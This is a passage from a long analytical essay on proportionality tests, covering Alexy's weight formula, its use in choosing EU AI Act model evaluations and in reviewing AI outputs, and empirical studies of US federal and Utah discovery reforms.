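| Iᵢ | How severely the ban restricts liberty | 2 (moderate) |
| Wᵢ | Abstract weight of liberty | 1 |
| Rᵢ | Certainty that the ban restricts liberty | 1 |
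| Iⱼ | Harm to public health and other collective goods without the ban | 4 (serious) |
| Wⱼ | Abstract weight of those goods, treated as equal | 1 |
| Rⱼ | Certainty that the ban is needed to prevent the harm | ½ |

The top of the fraction is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, and the bottom is 4 × 1 × ½ = 2. The result is 1, so the ban stands. If the restriction of liberty had counted as serious, the result would have been 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the ban would have failed.

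Alexy obtained the 2 for liberty by working backwards. The court upheld the ban, and no harm can score higher than 4 on this scale, so the judges must have considered the restriction moderate at most. This reveals an unstated assumption, but it can't show that the assumption was right.

The reliability term is probably the most useful part for AI oversight, because it gives less weight to a benefit when the evidence for it is weak. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) take a similar position, based on Indian constitutional law, in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that a benefit that depends on an AI system's inference should count only as far as the evidence supports the inference. In one of their examples, an employer uses a system that predicts how long applicants would stay in a job, and treats a low score as a sign of poor diligence.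 The predictions could be accurate without measuring diligence, so the employer couldn't justify the system by pointing to the benefits of hiring diligent people.

### Do rights and costs share a scale?

Many lawyers think that balancing requires judges to compare things with no common measure. In 1988 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia likened it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that, without rational standards, judges weigh interests either arbitrarily or by unexamined custom.

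Alexy replies that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution, not the things themselves, and that a rough scale such as light, moderate and serious is enough for this. His example is a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 German marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious restriction of free expression. It regarded the first insult as a moderate harm at most, because the magazine had given many people joke descriptions of this kind, and ruled that it could not justify damages. It considered the second a serious humiliation and let the damages for it stand.

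These rankings are fairly persuasive, even though free speech and dignity can't be measured in units, but they depend on judges agreeing about what counts as serious. In *On Apples and Oranges*, Borowski defends a limited version of Alexy's claim, that balancing leads to one rational answer in some cases but not all. He adds that critics demand more certainty from balancing than any other kind of legal interpretation provides. He also notes that the legal scholar T. Alexander Aleinikoff, whom opponents of balancing often cite, wrote that apples and oranges can be weighed or priced by the pound. Aleinikoff worried instead that judges might not find a scale independent of their personal preferences.

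The numbers in the formula are harder to defend. Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, objects that light, moderate and serious are only a ranking. A ranking doesn't show that a serious harm is twice as bad as a moderate one, so Alexy could just as well have used 1, 10 and 15. In the cannabis case, those numbers would turn the tie into 10 ÷ (15 × ½), or about 1.33, and the ban would be unconstitutional even though the judges' opinions about liberty, health and the evidence were the same.

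Borowski, responding to an earlier article by Petersen, argued that judges need to know only which side weighs more, not by how much, and that Alexy uses numbers only as an illustration. Knowing which side weighs more is enough when judges compare only how serious two harms are, but once they have to discount one harm for weak evidence, the result depends on how much more serious one harm is than the other.

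Petersen doesn't conclude that judges should stop balancing, since people routinely choose between values that have no common measure. He also found that German judges rarely strike down laws by weighing one value directly against another. Of the Constitutional Court's published decisions that overturned a statute at the balancing step, he classified more than 85 percent as resting on narrower grounds. For example, the state of Hesse required publishers to give libraries a free copy of every publication, including expensive art catalogues with small print runs. The court accepted the aim but ruled that the state had to compensate publishers when the cost was substantial, which did not require deciding how much public access to art books is worth.

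### Applying the steps to tests of AI models

In February 2026 Mougán and colleagues applied suitability, necessity and balancing to the tests that the AI Act requires of advanced models. Several of them work for the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) presents the work as a contribution by its staff, not the Commission's own view.

Under the paper's suitability requirement, a test must provide enough information about a particular risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's ability, relate to that risk and follow sound measurement practice. A test that every model passes is a poor choice because it can't show which model is more dangerous. The paper doesn't set a minimum score for any of these qualities and leaves that to case-by-case judgement with advice from scientists.

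To judge necessity, they compare equally informative tests and keep the least burdensome one. Burden includes computing, staff time and test development, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. They plot burden against effectiveness on a graph, where each testing method is a curve and each point on the curve is one version of the test. A method has many versions because an evaluator can make it more informative and more burdensome, for instance by using more samples.

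Suppose one test takes 10 days and another takes 20 but provides no more information. This rules out the 20-day test, but not a 40-day test that provides more information than either. The remaining tests form what economists call a Pareto frontier, meaning that for each one, no other test provides at least as much information with a smaller burden. Balancing then means choosing one of these tests.

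That choice depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident evaluators are in that estimate, how large the company is, and how far it created its own constraints. Mougán and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a higher risk. They give considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are confident enough, because EU law also requires authorities to take precautions when a risk is uncertain.

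### Three cyber evaluations

Their worked example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They compare three existing tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Failure suggests low risk; success is only a weak warning | Low |
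| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of attack tasks in conditions closer to a security expert's work | How far the model gets and where it fails | Higher, because evaluators must set up several systems |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | A more realistic and statistically firmer estimate of ability | Apparently the highest |

The necessity test does not rule out any of the three methods, because each has versions that are the cheapest way to reach a particular level of effectiveness. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval at first, and add BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

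Mougán and colleagues don't choose a test, and they give no figures for how burdensome or informative any of them is. They describe weighing information against burden as an open challenge that needs new metrics, and they expect the final choice to require a "normative judgment". Even the necessity step takes some judgement, because one test may be more informative than another about one aspect of a risk but less informative about a different aspect. Their method is good at ruling out wasteful tests. The example doesn't show whether two regulators using it would choose the same test, although researchers have run experiments on how lawyers apply proportionality rules.

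### Using the steps to review outputs

Applying these steps to single outputs is an inference. A review would be suitable if it could detect the error at all, and necessary if no less burdensome check would detect it just as well. Balancing would then mean deciding whether the remaining gain is worth the time.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system writes 1,000 letters a day about prescription changes, and 20 of them give the wrong dose. The hospital is considering four kinds of check.

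| Check | Wrong doses caught, out of 20 | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reads the letter | 0 | 17 |
| Software compares the letter with the patient's record | 14 | 1 |
| A pharmacist reads the letter and the record | 13 | 50 |
| The software, then the pharmacist | 18 | 51 |

The clerk's review isn't suitable, because a wrong dose looks as plausible as a correct one to someone who can't see the record. The 17 hours would only give the impression of oversight. The pharmacist's review on its own seems unnecessary, since the software catches more errors in a fiftieth of the time. But the pharmacist finds four errors that the software misses, perhaps because the record is wrong. Before dropping this review, the hospital should find out whether those four errors are the most dangerous ones.

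That leaves the software alone or the software followed by the pharmacist. The pharmacist would catch 13 errors working alone but adds only four after the software has run, so each extra error caught takes 12.5 hours. Those four errors are the marginal gain that Powell's second factor covers. A figure based on a guess about the pharmacist's catch rate should count for less than one from a trial, much as Alexy gives less weight to uncertain facts.

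Timing also affects how much a safeguard helps. Powell could accept a later hearing partly because back pay would make up for much of the loss. If patients don't start a new dose for three days, the pharmacist could check the letters after they go out and still correct them in time. But if a patient has already taken the wrong dose, a later correction may not make up for the harm the way back pay can.

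The hospital still has to decide whether 12.5 hours is too much for one error, and putting a price on a patient's health would bring back the problem of a common scale. If its review budget is fixed, it can avoid part of that problem by comparing letter checks with what the pharmacists would otherwise do. If they could prevent ten equally serious dosing errors by spending the same 50 hours on the wards, the hospital could compare ten errors with four. The comparison is harder when the errors differ in seriousness. For that, judges in negligence cases have the Learned Hand formula, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. The hospital may also have less freedom to choose if the EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to its system.

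## Do multi-factor proportionality rules change decisions?

It is hard to tell whether the rules committee's repeated instructions to limit discovery worked, because lawyers settle many discovery questions without asking a judge. Surveys, published rulings and experiments suggest that the 2015 change got people to talk about proportionality, but the evidence that it changed how much discovery anyone received is much weaker.

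### What discovery cost before 2015

In 2009 the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the federal courts, surveyed lawyers whose cases had ended in the last quarter of 2008. *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) reports that 2,690 of the 5,685 lawyers contacted replied (47 percent). Most questions were about one particular case, which makes the answers more useful than general impressions. The sample left out cases that closed within 60 days, and the figures below cover cases with some discovery.

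| | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of the whole case | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Median share of that cost spent on discovery | 20% | 27% |
| Median stakes | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Median cost of discovery as a share of the stakes | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| The same share at the 95th percentile | 25% | 30.5% |
| Thought discovery cost too much for the stakes | 23% | 27.2% |

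A defendant who spent $20,000 in total, 27 percent of it on discovery, would have paid $5,400 for discovery. The stakes are the gap between the best and worst outcomes the client could realistically expect.

Disproportionate discovery seems to have been a problem in a minority of cases. More than half of the lawyers on each side thought the cost was just right for the stakes, and some thought it was too low. But in one case in twenty, the defendant's discovery costs were more than 30.5 percent of the stakes. Among plaintiffs' lawyers, 36 percent said discovery had produced too little information and 7.5 percent said too much. Defendants' lawyers also said "too little" more often than "too much". A reform that only cut discovery would have addressed the less common complaint.

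Lawyers' views on whether the cost was excessive loosely tracked its share of the stakes. Among defendants' lawyers who considered the cost just right, the median reported was 2.5 percent of the stakes. Among those who rated it excessive, by choosing 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, the medians were 5.7, 10.9 and 7.0 percent respectively. The median fell between 6 and 7, although only 40 people chose 7. When a defendant cared most about something other than money, such as its reputation or a legal precedent, the median was 4.8 percent, compared with 3.0 percent when such concerns hardly mattered. Lawyers were apparently already adjusting their effort to the importance of the issues, at least to some extent.

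The survey couldn't include people who never sued because they expected discovery to cost too much. Lawyers may also be reluctant to call discovery excessive when they earn money from it. About half of the lawyers on each side said discovery costs had no effect on the chance of a settlement, and under 3 percent said the case would not have settled without those costs.

Reda, in *Producing Procedural Inequality Through the Empirical Turn*, argues that the rules committee misinterpreted its data when it prepared the 2015 amendments. Reda says the members treated a choice about whose interests to protect as a technical question that could be answered with neutral data, but doesn't accuse them of bad faith. An employee who sues over discrimination usually needs documents that the employer holds, so a higher barrier to discovery hurts the employee more. The 2009 survey partly supports Reda, since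 it gives little sign of a general crisis. The committee's defenders can reply that a median doesn't show the few cases in which costs were excessive.

Those few cases also make any reform hard to evaluate. If the 2015 amendment had halved discovery costs in the most expensive 5 percent of cases and changed nothing else, the median cost would have stayed the same.

### Predictions of a large shift

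Few procedural reforms have caused as much alarm as these proposals. The committee received 2,345 written comments and heard more than 120 witnesses, while a later set of amendments drew 91 comments. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected to lose access to evidence they needed, and defense lawyers expected large savings. Moore criticized the changes in *The Anti-Plaintiff Pending Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* before they took effect. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the changes "may not look like a big deal at first glance, but they are".

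The first counts seemed to prove Roberts right. In *Mountain or Molehill?*, Baicker-McKee (2017) reported a "staggering change" in how often parties and courts used proportionality to narrow or reject requests because of their burden. Baicker-McKee called this a "seismic shift", at least in the short term, but acknowledged that the data could not show whether it would last.

A count of rulings that apply proportionality can rise even if judges decide exactly as before. Suppose a judge in 2014 refused an employee's request for a search of old emails as "unduly burdensome". In 2016 the same judge might refuse the same request as "not proportional to the needs of the case", using the language of the amended rule. The count would go up by one, although the employee's request was refused both times.

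### What Klonoff found in class actions

Klonoff (2018), in *Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions*, looked at outcomes as well as vocabulary. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Both sides tend to expect a great deal of discovery, so these are the cases where the amendment should have been most likely to save defendants money. Klonoff read every published ruling from December 2015 to April 2018 in which one side of a proposed class action had asked a judge to compel discovery, about 135 rulings.

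The amendment had made little difference. Judges wrote that the basic principles had not changed, and they kept citing cases from before 2015. They did not make the requesting party prove that its request was proportional. They still sent the parties away to negotiate or ordered samples, and they were especially willing to allow discovery of material that could help decide whether the case could proceed as a class action. When judges refused discovery, it was often because the lawyer requesting it had done poor work. Klonoff concluded that nearly every dispute would have ended the same way under the old rule.

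That conclusion depends on one reader's judgement, and Klonoff describes the study as anecdotal. The study didn't compare each ruling with a similar one from before the amendment. Klonoff also served on the committee from 2011 to 2017 and helped adopt the amendment. The committee always maintained that the amendment didn't change anyone's responsibilities, so the finding agrees with the committee's position. Still, both camps had predicted dramatic rulings, and someone who read all 135 decisions should have noticed any.

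Baicker-McKee and Klonoff can both be right. Judges may have mentioned proportionality far more often and allowed about as much discovery as before.

### Requests that nobody makes

Published rulings cover a small part of what happens in discovery. Klonoff cites an estimate that 2,354 class actions entered the federal courts in the first half of 2007. At that pace, about 11,400 would have entered during the 29 months that Klonoff studied, or 84 for every published ruling.

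Klonoff names three effects that the rulings can't reveal. People may decide not to sue because they doubt they will get the evidence they need. Lawyers may give up more in negotiations or ask for less from the beginning. In each case a stricter rule would reduce discovery without producing a ruling.

An invented example shows how badly comparing rulings can mislead. Employees' lawyers usually ask for ten years of emails, and employers offer five. When the two sides can't agree, they go to a judge, who sides with the employee in 60 of 100 disputes. Then judges become much stricter about these requests. The lawyers respond by asking for five years, and employers offer two. The disputes that reach a judge are about as evenly balanced as before, and the employee again wins 60 of 100. A researcher who compared the rulings would find no change, even though employees now get about half as many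 emails.

Researchers can see more by using court dockets, which list the motions in a case even if the judge never published an opinion. In an interrupted time series, a researcher might calculate the share of motions to compel that judges granted in each month before December 2015, extend that trend forward, and check whether the later months depart from it. This accounts for changes already under way. But it can't separate the amendment's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, and many federal courts and judges keep revising their local rules on discovery. Dockets also leave out requests that lawyers decided not to make.

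### What lawyers noticed

Lawyers know about some of the bargaining that judges never see. The *National Survey of Counsel Concerning 2015 Discovery Amendments* (2019), by the Bolch Judicial Institute at Duke University's law school, collected answers from 503 members of legal organisations. Of these, 180 usually represented plaintiffs, 241 usually represented defendants, and the rest represented both about equally.

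About 53 percent of respondents said the lawyers or the court always or usually discussed the proportionality factors when dealing with initial requests. Only 17 percent said parties always or usually asked for the most important information first and left broader requests for later. Asking in that order is one of the simplest ways to make discovery proportional, so lawyers seem to have adopted the rule's language more readily than its practice. Two-thirds reported no change in discovery motions.

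The two sides described the effects very differently.

| Answer | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| The factors always or usually came up | 59% | 49% |
| This saved money | 10% | 36% |
| This raised costs | 42% | 9% |
| The effect was unfair or very unfair | 54% | 4% |
| Courts always or usually made the requesting party show proportionality first | 53% | 21% |

Lawyers for opposite sides will naturally disagree about fairness, but the disagreement in the last row is more troubling because it concerns a fact about what courts do. Plaintiffs' lawyers were more than twice as likely to report that courts put the initial burden on the requesting party. The committee had said it did not intend this, and Klonoff did not find it in the class-action rulings. Some judges may impose the burden informally, in a conference or a phone call that leaves no published opinion. Lawyers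 may also be more likely to remember the occasions when it hurt them.

Answers to most of the survey's questions about frequency are ambiguous, because the options were "always", "usually", "no change", "seldom" and "never". A lawyer who chose "usually" might have meant that people discussed the factors more than before 2015, or that they discussed them often. The lawyers were also volunteers from organisations with strong views on the amendments, so they may not represent the profession.

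A repeat of the 2009 survey would have made a better comparison. The Bolch Judicial Institute attempted one in February 2019, sending similar questions to a random sample of lawyers whose cases had recently ended. Only 91 replied, and the institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) warns that this is too few to support conclusions.

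### Sixteen versions of a military plan

An experiment avoids the problem of missing requests, because the researcher decides which cases people see. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) report what they describe as the first experiment on proportionality judgements. They studied the test for public measures rather than the discovery factors, but in applying either, a lawyer has to decide whether a burden is worth what it achieves.

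The participants were 331 Israeli legal experts. Half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the other half worked in the public or private sector. Each read one randomly assigned version of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The 16 versions combined four descriptions of the plan's goal with four levels of danger to people's rights. The participants then answered a yes-or-no question about each step of the test and rated the plan's overall proportionality from 1 to 6.

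| Change to the plan | Change in the probability of judging it proportionate |
|---|---|
| It prevents an attack instead of punishing a past one | +20.0 points |
| The attack it prevents would be severe | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| The targets are senior figures | +7.6 points (not significant) |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 points (borderline) |
| The target is outside the city, with less risk to bystanders | +23.7 points |
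| The targets are on a motorcycle, so there are no other passengers | +1.9 points (not significant) |

The experts responded to the facts roughly as the legal test requires. They approved plans more often when the plans had a better goal or put fewer people at risk. Each expert read a randomly assigned version, so this is good evidence that proportionality judgements are not arbitrary.

Participants' political views also mattered a great deal. Each participant gave their position on Israel's political scale, which runs from hawks, who take a harder line in the Arab-Israeli conflict, to doves. Excluding the few at either extreme, the probability of judging a plan proportionate was 90.9 percent for hawks, 78.1 percent for people in the centre and 52.1 percent for doves. The gap of almost 39 points between hawks and doves is larger than the effect of any single fact, and about equal to the combined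 effect of the three changes that reduced the danger to people's rights.

Hawks and doves adjusted their answers to the facts by similar amounts, as far as the researchers could detect. The two groups seem to have started from different positions and moved in the same direction. The researchers could not assign political views at random, so something else that hawks have in common might explain part of the gap between the groups.

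The experts' judgements did not change with the severity of the prevented attack. Severity ought to be central to any judgement of proportionality. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues were surprised by the result and suggest that the wording may have been too weak or the sample too small. Only about 83 people read each description of the goal, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives some reason to check whether people who weigh harms notice the size of a harm as well as its kind.

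The researchers found that the full test made experts neither more responsive to facts nor less dependent on their politics than the balancing question alone, although they had expected both. If anything, political views were slightly more strongly associated with the result of the full test. But every participant answered every question, and the balancing question came after the others, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the plans without going through the steps first.

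Targeted killing is unusually divisive in Israel, so politics might matter less in a dispute over emails. *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (van Aaken and Sarel, 2022) used invented cases to test whether a different factor, the framing of a case, affects judgements of proportionality.

### A policy that says "consider the risk"

A list of factors can give people a shared vocabulary and a set of topics to argue about, and lawyers' answers and the early counts of rulings support this. In the experiment, experts who applied a proportionality test did take account of relevant facts. There is no comparably good evidence that adding factors to a rule, or moving them to a more prominent place, changes how much discovery people get. But the studies of rulings are too weak to rule out an effect, especially on requests that lawyers no longer make.

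None of these studies involved AI outputs, so applying them to AI oversight is an inference. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft letters that accept or refuse claims, and its policy tells reviewers to "consider the risk" of each letter before sending it. One reviewer trusts the system and sends nine letters in ten after a quick look. Another distrusts it and opens the customer's file for half of them. Both can honestly say they considered the risk. Under this policy, a customer's chance of a careful review would depend on who was working that day, much as a plan's chance of approval depended on whether a hawk or a dove read it.

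The instruction would probably help the insurer less than the factors help a court. In court, two opponents use the factors to organise their arguments, and a judge can notice when one of them, like the coal company Oxbow, argues only about cost. A reviewer reading a letter alone has nobody to point out that a refusal would leave someone without a home. The reviewer may also only have to click a button, whereas a judge has to give reasons that a higher court may read.

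The insurer would learn more about the policy's effect from how long reviewers spend on each letter than from how many review notes mention risk. Mentions of risk would probably rise as soon as the policy took effect, just as mentions of proportionality did, so the insurer shouldn't judge the policy by them. If reviewers spend two minutes on a £200 refusal and two minutes on a £50,000 refusal, the instruction has not changed how they divide their time.

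The insurer could also run a small version of the Israeli experiment. Each reviewer would get the same 40 letters, except for one fact that the insurer varies at random, such as the claim amount or whether the customer is in hospital. This would show which facts affect decisions and how much reviewers differ. If the amount makes no difference, reminding reviewers to consider the risk is unlikely to help. The insurer could instead require them to open the file for every refusal above a certain sum.

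The insurer can find out what its policy missed by keeping every letter that its reviewers chose not to open and checking a random sample. Researchers who study courts cannot do the same, because nobody can count the discovery requests that lawyers decided not to make.

Telling reviewers to consider the risk is still somewhat useful in situations that nobody foresaw. For situations it can foresee, the insurer can state in advance how much review each kind of letter gets, as Utah's courts do for discovery, so that less depends on the reviewer's outlook.

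## Do fixed tiers set by the amount at stake work in court?

In November 2011 Utah's state courts began sorting cases into tiers by how much money the parties claimed, with fixed limits on discovery for each tier. Cases then finished sooner and more of them settled. But Utah changed several rules at once, so the effect of the limits is hard to isolate. Some plaintiffs also seem to have overstated their claims to get more discovery, and cases in the middle tier later took longer than similar cases had before the reform.

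### Three tiers

Utah modelled its court rules on the federal ones, but the state's drafting committee came to think this was a mistake, because the federal rules suited complex disputes over large sums. Most Utah cases were smaller, and many people could no longer afford to sue in the state's courts. In *New Utah Rule 26*, Favro and Pullan (2012), the second of whom sat on the committee, wrote that use of the federal proportionality rule had until recently been "sporadic at best".

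Utah's limits apply without anyone asking a judge. The table shows what each side gets.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages claimed | $50,000 or less | More than $50,000 but less than $300,000 | $300,000 or more |
| Hours of depositions | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Written questions | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests for documents | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests to admit a fact | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Days to finish | 120 | 180 | 210 |

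In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. The limits on hours and days don't cover expert witnesses, who have their own rules. Cases that aren't about money usually go into Tier 2. Utah Courts' *Rules of Civil Procedure* now include a fourth tier for family cases, which used to be in Tier 2.

Suppose a homeowner sues a roofer for $30,000 over a leak. The homeowner gets three hours to question the roofer and the crew, and can make five requests for documents. If the roofer countersues for an unpaid bill of $25,000, the case moves up to Tier 2, because the rule adds up what all the parties claim.

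A party that has used up its limits can seek "extraordinary discovery." If both sides agree, they file a statement that the extra discovery is necessary and proportional, and their lawyers confirm that they have consulted their clients. Under the 2011 version of the rules, the clients also had to approve a budget. If the sides disagree, the party that wants more must ask the judge. That party must always show that its request is relevant and proportional, a burden that the federal committee chose not to impose.

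Extra time is easier to get. Under Rule 29 of the Utah Rules of Civil Procedure, the parties can agree to extend a deadline without saying anything about proportionality. They need the court's approval only if the extension would interfere with a court order, a hearing or a trial.

The reform also expanded automatic disclosure. Without being asked, each side now has to hand over the documents it may use at trial and a summary of what its witnesses are likely to say. A party that fails to do this on time usually can't use the evidence.

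### More settlements and faster cases

In a 2015 evaluation, the National Center for State Courts compared cases filed in the first half of 2011 with cases filed in the first half of 2012, and followed both groups until June 2014. Defendants filed an answer in only 18 percent of the earlier cases and 16 percent of the later ones. Discovery is rare when the defendant doesn't answer, so most of the comparisons cover only the cases with an answer.

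The next table gives the figures before and after the reform. The last column is calculated from the evaluation's counts of open cases.

| Type of case | Share of finished cases that settled | Share with a discovery dispute in court | Share still open after 540 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, debt collection | 18% → 19% | 2.2% → 5.6% | 12% → 5% |
| Tier 1, other | 30% → 43% | 6.2% → 1.7% | 30% → 16% |
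| Tier 2, except family cases | 33% → 49% | 10.2% → 8.3% | 34% → 23% |
| Tier 3 | 38% → 56% | 18.3% → 10.9% | 60% → 36% |

Outside debt collection, settlement rates rose by 13 to 18 percentage points. The fall in disputes was clear only in the smallest cases. The Tier 2 change could easily be due to chance, and the Tier 3 change was of borderline statistical significance. In debt collection, disputes more than doubled, perhaps because collection lawyers began to file routine motions or because debtors began to demand proof of what they owed.

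Nobody measured whether the reform saved money, because the evaluators had no cost figures from before it. The number of new lawsuits did not rise, although the evaluators had expected cheaper discovery to encourage more people with small claims to sue. Hannaford-Agor (2018), in *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform*, later estimated that each party to a contract case could save as much as $58,000 by settling instead of going to trial. Few parties would save close to that much, because only about 2 percent of contested cases outside family law ended in a trial.

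Lawyers were less positive about the limits than the court records would suggest. In the evaluation's survey, more lawyers disagreed than agreed that the limits had made their case faster or cheaper. But only 19 percent replied, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply. In every tier, far more lawyers agreed than disagreed that the amount of discovery had suited the case.

### Requests for more, and missed deadlines

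Very few parties asked for more than the standard amount, though the evaluators had expected many to. According to the evaluation, parties made agreed requests in 0.9 percent of cases and contested motions in 0.4 percent. The first figure may be slightly too low, because the evaluation also lists 99 agreed requests among 7,555 cases, which is 1.3 percent. Many of the agreed requests came from large cases. Parties agreed on a request in 16 percent of Tier 3 cases, compared with 0.4 percent of Tier 1 cases. Judges turned down only four of the 64 requests on which they issued an order.

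The simplest explanation is that the limits were high enough. In nearly a third of the Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases in the survey, lawyers reported that neither side had used any formal discovery, so the limits didn't restrict them. In cases with discovery, lawyers generally reported staying within the limits on questions, requests and depositions more than 90 percent of the time.

Judges offered another explanation in group discussions with the evaluators. They suspected that lawyers routinely agreed on extra discovery among themselves and told the court only if they ran out of time. Early results from the survey provide a little direct evidence of this. In seven of the 13 cases where discovery had gone over the limits, the lawyers had gone ahead after a judge refused permission. Court records can't show how common such side agreements were, because lawyers don't normally file their discovery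 requests with the court.

Lawyers kept to the deadlines much less often than to the other limits. In surveyed cases where discovery was complete, lawyers reported finishing the main part of it on time in 38 percent of Tier 1 cases, 25 percent of Tier 2 cases and no Tier 3 cases. Late Tier 1 cases took an average of 267 days, more than twice the limit. These figures are rough because some lawyers seem to have confused one case with another.

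The court records also suggest that many parties ran late. Parties are supposed to file a certificate when discovery is finished and the case is ready for trial, but the evaluators found one in 91 of the 1,543 cases where it was due. Utah's lawyers had often ignored this requirement before the reform too, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of delay. But 40 percent of the cases without one were still open more than six months after it was due.

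Cases finished sooner even though lawyers missed most of the deadlines, perhaps because a deadline can speed people up even if they miss it. A lawyer who used to take 18 months might take a year after getting notice of a six-month deadline.

### Tier inflation

A plaintiff with a $45,000 claim can take three hours of depositions but can't send any written questions. Claiming $51,000 would raise those limits to 15 hours and ten questions. Tier inflation means overstating the stakes of a case to move it into a higher tier.

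The evaluators saw signs of it in the share of cases in each tier. After the reform, Tier 1's share of contested cases fell from 66 to 61 percent, while Tier 2's grew from 32 to 36 percent and Tier 3's from 1 to 3 percent. Among general civil cases, excluding debt collection but including contract disputes, the Tier 1 share fell from 65 to 52 percent.

The evaluators also looked at what plaintiffs won, to check whether people had started suing over larger sums. Excluding family cases, the share of Tier 2 judgments under $50,000, small enough for Tier 1, rose from 31 to 48 percent. If the cases had become larger, the awards should have grown as well.

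An honest plaintiff can claim $80,000 and win $40,000, which helps to explain why the figure was already 31 percent before plaintiffs had a reason to aim for a tier. The rise is harder to explain without exaggeration, though settlements may have contributed. Fewer cases reached a judgment after the reform, and if the larger ones were more likely to settle, the remaining judgments would have been smaller even if no one exaggerated. There is fairly good evidence that plaintiffs inflated some claims, but it doesn't show how much.

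Parties amended their claims after filing in fewer than 1 percent of contested cases, so lawyers who wanted a higher tier probably chose the amount with that in mind when they filed. The evaluators found no sign that people without lawyers contributed to the inflated claims.

Some plaintiffs may have had a better reason to want a higher tier. One lawyer wrote in the survey that "Justice should not have a price tag on it", and complained that many cases worth less than $50,000 matter enormously to the people involved. The person who sued for $500 after the police stopped them handing out leaflets would be in Tier 1, along with someone suing over a faulty sofa. Utah's rule partly deals with this, because the leaflet case would go into Tier 2 if the plaintiff also asked the court to order a change in police policy.

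### What a before-and-after comparison can't separate

Tier inflation makes the results for each tier less reliable. Suppose a lawyer moves a simple $45,000 dispute into Tier 2 by claiming $51,000. The average Tier 2 case is now smaller and probably easier to settle, so Tier 2's results appear to improve even though no case has gone better.

The types of case changed too. Torts, which are claims for harm such as injuries in a car accident, rose from 17 percent of contested cases before the reform to 47 percent afterwards. These figures exclude debt collection and family cases, and cases that the evaluators couldn't place in a tier. The evaluators attributed the increase to defendants answering tort claims more often. It may also have arisen because many earlier plaintiffs had not stated an amount, so their cases couldn't be placed in a tier. Utah lawyers estimated that 81 percent of car-accident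 cases settle, compared with 55 percent of business cases. The larger share of torts could therefore have raised the settlement rate even if the new rules had no effect, and the published rates don't adjust for this.

The combined figures for all contested cases are less exposed to both problems, because moving a case between tiers doesn't change those figures. The share of contested cases still open after 540 days fell from 21 percent before the reform to 11 percent afterwards.

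But something other than the discovery limits may have caused part of the rise in settlements. Settlements also became more common in cases that the defendant never answered, where there would have been almost no discovery to limit. In Tier 3, for example, they rose from 12 to 21 percent of these cases. The evaluators call this a possible "shadow effect", in which defence lawyers who knew about the new rules began negotiating as soon as they received the complaint. Settlements could equally have been rising for an unrelated reason, such as the recovery from the 2008 recession. In Tier 3 and in Tier 1 cases other than debt collection, outcomes in 2008 looked much like those just before the reform, so the later rise is harder to explain as a return to normal. In Tier 2, outcomes in 2008 were closer to those after the reform, so part of the increase there may have been a return to normal.

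Even if the reform caused all of the improvement, the comparison couldn't show which part of the reform was responsible. Utah introduced the limits, the automatic disclosures, the penalties for late evidence and the burden on the requesting party on the same day. One district also replaced long written arguments about discovery disputes with a statement of no more than four pages, and other districts soon copied it. That change alone might have reduced the number of disputes or settled them faster. Courts were also reorganising their staff and moving to electronic filing during the same period. The evaluators could rule out the possibility that the gains came only from judges who managed their cases actively, because cases sped up by similar amounts in districts with and without that tradition.

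Researchers can often learn more by comparing cases just above and just below a threshold, because a $49,000 claim and a $51,000 claim should be nearly identical except for their discovery limits. This wouldn't work well in Utah, because plaintiffs who wanted more discovery could claim just enough to cross the threshold. A better test would have been to introduce the limits first in some randomly chosen districts and the disclosure rules first in the others.

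### Texas, New Hampshire and England

Comparing other states is a rough substitute for that test, because they changed different things. In March 2013 Texas introduced a single set of limits for cases worth $100,000 or less. Each case gets six hours of depositions, 15 written questions and 15 requests for documents. The parties have to finish within 180 days of the first request, and the trial has to follow within 90 days. Hannaford-Agor reports that in five urban counties the settlement rate rose from 49 to 66 percent and settlements came about five months earlier. More than a third of the cases needed no formal discovery beyond mandatory disclosures. In torts other than car accidents, though, settlements became less common because more cases went to trial. That may count as a success, since one aim was to make a trial affordable for people who wanted one.

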